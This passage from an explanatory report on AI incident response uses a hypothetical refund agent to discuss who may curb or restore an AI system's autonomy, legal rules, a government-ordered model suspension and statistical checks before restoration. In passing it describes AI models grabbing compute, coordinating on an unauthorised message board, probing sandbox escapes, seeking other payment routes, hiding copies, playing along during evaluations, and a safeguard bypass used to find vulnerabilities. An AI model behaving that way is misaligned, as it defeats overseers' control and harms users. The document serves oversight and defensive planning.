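At the shop, spending five minutes on these questions would cost $400 during a typical fault and up to $2,000 in the worst case. The operators could first cap refunds at $40 a minute, which would limit the loss to $200 while they check. The cap may delay some refunds the agent has already promised, so staff should look for those first.

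## Who may order a reduction, and when is autonomy restored?

The person who notices a fault can cap refunds in seconds if they have the authority. If a night clerk at the refund shop first has to spend 40 minutes reaching a manager, a typical fault will cost the shop $3,200 in the meantime. Organisations therefore need to decide in advance who may reduce an AI system's scope or autonomy alone, whom that person must consult, and who may restore it.

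### Who decides

O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting one team in charge of the whole process. This could be a security operations centre, which monitors a company's systems around the clock. The response plan should specify who makes each decision and who substitutes when a senior decision-maker is unavailable.

In one hypothetical case, an AI model hijacks other users' requests at night to get more computing power, and customers start receiving replies unrelated to their prompts. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the plan, decides that the risk and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown without further approval, and turns the model off.

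O'Brien and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how widely to share this authority. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. When more people can order a stop, both necessary and unnecessary stops become more likely. Suppose each of the shop's ten clerks would raise a false alarm once every 200 hours, so that the shop has one every 20 hours. If each false alarm imposes the refund cap for half an hour, the average cost is $2.50 an hour. If each starts eight hours of approval mode, the average cost is $240 an hour. The shop can therefore afford to let every clerk impose the refund cap, but not start approval mode.

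People with the authority to order a reduction can't use it well if they don't know what the agents are doing. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July 2026 outage didn't know about the agents' message board, which other staff had already seen. OpenAI has since begun adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. OpenAI's technical report lists these decisions but doesn't name who will make them. The protocol will also list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination in May, before anyone had evidence of harm.

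The right to stop a test is also of little use to someone who has to find every run by hand. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by task or agent type.

Restoring a system usually requires more people than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which paused after a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial without the other's agreement. The board then investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators had to review before the trial resumed. Before AstraZeneca could continue one of its trials, regulators in five countries, including the UK and India, had to agree. O'Brien and colleagues concede that such a process can be cumbersome.

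The shop might divide the rights like this:

| Reduction | Who may order it alone | Whom they tell or consult | Who may restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | Any clerk, or the alarm software | Tell the shift supervisor | The supervisor, after checking a sample |
| Approval mode | The shift supervisor | Tell the operations manager | The operations manager |
| Removing payments or email | The on-call engineer | Consult the supervisor about promised refunds, for at most five minutes | The operations manager and an engineer who did not make the repair |
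| Full shutdown | The operations manager, or the on-call engineer if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes | Tell the shop's owner | The owner, on the advice of both |

### What discourages companies from acting

People authorized to reduce an AI system's scope or autonomy may still hesitate to do so. A company that withdraws a model loses revenue while the model is off, and may permanently lose customers to competitors. Products that customers have built on the model may break. Contracts that promise minimum uptime or quick repairs can add to the pressure, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend including exceptions for emergencies.

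Withdrawing a model causes more disruption as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, its model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it.

A company also bears the full cost of a reduction, but often only part of the harm that the reduction prevents. In the earlier example of a refund agent that may be emailing personal details to strangers, the expected harm after one alarm was about $8,300 an hour, and approval mode cost $600. Most of that harm falls on customers. If the shop expected to pay for only 5% of it, through compensation and lost business, its own expected loss would be about $410 an hour. That is less than the cost of approval mode, so a manager who considered only the shop's accounts would leave the agent running as before.

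Competition makes this worse because a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one, and withdrawing a model achieves less if rivals or freely downloadable models soon offer the same abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering customers an earlier model or a refund, and reserving the right to restrict a model in its terms of use. Those measures address customers' losses but do little about competitors. Each company would lose less by stopping if its competitors slowed down too, and in August 2026 Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development.

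The reductions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in July 2026 are weak evidence that companies can overcome these pressures, because most of those reductions affected tests and training, which no customers depended on.

### Legal requirements

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, says people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Bringing an agent to a safe state is harder than giving it a stop button. Stopping the refund agent after it had promised a customer money, but before it had paid, would arguably not meet the requirement. The rule doesn't require any option between normal operation and a full stop.

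Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but the Act doesn't require them. Article 26 comes closest to a rule on who may order a reduction. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

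None of these duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the deadline for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how developers can comply. The shop's agent probably wouldn't be subject to these duties anyway, since the Act doesn't class handling refunds as high-risk.

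Trading firms in the EU already have a more exact duty. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the function or be in constant contact with someone who does. The function can't reverse a completed trade, so a firm with Knight Capital's problem would still have to use it quickly.

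UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can stay in their lane without the driver's help, makes the reduction automatic. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds, then turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops (a "minimal-risk manoeuvre"). After such a stop, the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. It advises organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. Superseding or disengaging a system could include a partial reduction in its scope or autonomy, so the framework covers more options than Article 14 does.

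### When a government orders the reduction

In June 2026 the US government ordered a reduction that Anthropic thought unjustified. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either version.

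The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models remained available. A company may have to restrict more than a government orders if its software can't apply the order precisely. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), which attributes the directive to the White House, describes frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and tech industries.

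According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was prompted by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wanted them to use a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

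Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its models back. A government may also have good reason to act before it has all the facts, because it can't undo a serious cyberattack. But officials who act on incomplete evidence need to explain what would persuade them to lift the restriction, and the directive doesn't seem to have included that explanation.

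The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the less protected version, came back first because the government could approve its users individually.

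Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so part of the reduction remained after the order ended.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the government's concern about foreign nationals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic solved the problem or the government stopped considering it one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate them by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and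 to find. Governments could use a scale like this to set thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions.

### Restoring autonomy

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat "resets the clock" to where it stood before the containment. The paper is about catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, but OpenAI's early return to cyber testing in July was a smaller example of relaxing containment too soon.

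The paper recommends different rules for accidents and for systems that work against their operators. Circuit breakers suit accidents and should be quick to reset, though the system should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Against a system that resists control, operators should keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system may hide or leave copies of itself. The shop could apply the same distinction. If its agent only misread photographs, the shop can restore it soon after the repair. If the agent responded to the loss of its payment tool by looking for another way to pay, the shop should find out what else it tried before restoring it.

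After repairing the agent, the shop could restore it in this order:

1. Run the repaired agent on the claims from the incident, with no connection to payments or email, and compare its decisions with the correct ones.
2. Restart the subagents and let the agent recommend decisions on new claims, while clerks make the payments.
3. Return email, with a short delay during which staff can stop a message.
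4. Return payments for claims under $20, then for all claims, with the $2,400 hourly cap still in place.
5. Remove the cap last, and keep enough clerks on call to go back to approval mode.

The shop checks the results of each step before taking the next. If it restored the AI's access to email and payments at the same time and customers then complained about missing money, it would have to investigate both.

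OpenAI was more careful after its second reduction. It let each workload return only under its own set of restrictions, which covered the network, the prompt, monitoring and review. Lower-risk cyber tests also needed clearance, and ExploitGym stayed off. Anthropic froze its training environments in April and asked the staff responsible for each one to test and repair it. Every repaired environment then had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. OpenAI's conditions mainly address what an agent can reach, while Anthropic's address what a model might learn, so a company with both problems would need both kinds of check.

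Anthropic also gives the outside organisations that test its models a procedure to follow before each series of tests. The testers should ask the model to try to escape from its sandbox, and to stop and report if it gets out. They should supervise it closely, give it no internet access, and ideally put a second sandbox around the first. OpenAI could have tested its rebuilt server in a similar way before resuming the tests on July 7.

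Reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. At the shop, the clerks with the longest queues may be the most eager to end approval mode, so someone else should check the evidence.

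### How many clean refunds are enough?

Twenty correct approvals nearly rule out the original fault, but they are much weaker evidence against a smaller one that the repair missed or introduced. Suppose each refund independently has a probability *p* of being wrong. The chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

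(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 600 refunds without an error, the bound is 0.5%, meaning that an agent with an error rate of 0.5% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of making no errors. The table assumes that a healthy agent approves 420 claims an hour and that a clerk spends two minutes, or $1 in wages, checking each one.

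| Clean refunds in a row | Upper bound on error rate | Time for the agent to issue them | Cost of checking | Loss per hour at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 minutes | $20 | About $2,300 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1 hour 26 minutes | $600 | $84 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 7 hours | $3,000 | $17 |

The last 2,400 checks lower the possible loss by only $67 an hour. They may still be worth $2,400 if the shop plans to run the agent for months.

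The shop can still show an error rate below 0.5% after one wrong refund, but it needs about 950 refunds in total. It should set the number of refunds before the trial starts. If it plans to stop at 600 and continues to 950 only because it found an error, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculation also holds only if the clerks notice every error. If they catch 90% of bad refunds, finding none in 600 shows only that the error rate is below about 0.56%. If they hurry and catch 60%, the bound rises to 0.83%.

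A bigger problem is that refunds issued in the same hour aren't independent. The shop's faults occur in only 1 hour in 500, so an hour and a half without errors is almost no evidence that they have stopped. The shop has to count hours instead of refunds, and by the rule of three it needs 1,500 clean hours, or about nine weeks, to show that faults now occur in fewer than 1 hour in 500. It can't reasonably restrict the agent for that long, so it has to rely on having found the cause and on noticing quickly if the fault returns.

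The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trial. Suppose the agent failed on photographs of broken glass, which accompany 2% of refunds. A trial of 600 refunds would include about 12 of them, and 12 clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. The shop should therefore collect more of these claims, including those from the incident. Similarly, results from a quiet week in March can't show how the agent will handle the rush after Christmas.

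On July 6, OpenAI's rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach the internet. Even if those had been independent trials, three blocked attempts would be compatible with up to 63% of attempts succeeding. But an agent looking for a way out keeps trying new routes, and it needs only one to work. The rule of three suits accidental errors, but it can badly underestimate the danger from an agent that is searching for a gap.

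The trial also fails if the agent behaves differently during tests. Even simple software can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests in the same laboratory would have increased statistical confidence in the wrong result. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues raised the possibility that a deceptive AI model could recognise an evaluation and "play along" until it was over.

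An agent can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, being told it was in a simulation may have made Claude more willing to attack real systems. A test that looks artificial can therefore make an agent seem either safer or more dangerous than it is.

The best trial for the refund agent is its ordinary work. In approval mode, the agent may be able to detect that a clerk reviews every payment. Once it pays claims by itself again, the shop can check a random sample of refunds afterwards, so the agent can't predict which ones a clerk will see. Any mistakes will already have cost money, so the cap should stay on during the trial. The cap of $2,400 an hour allows 60 refunds of $40, so the agent will take ten hours to issue 600 refunds and 50 hours to issue 3,000.
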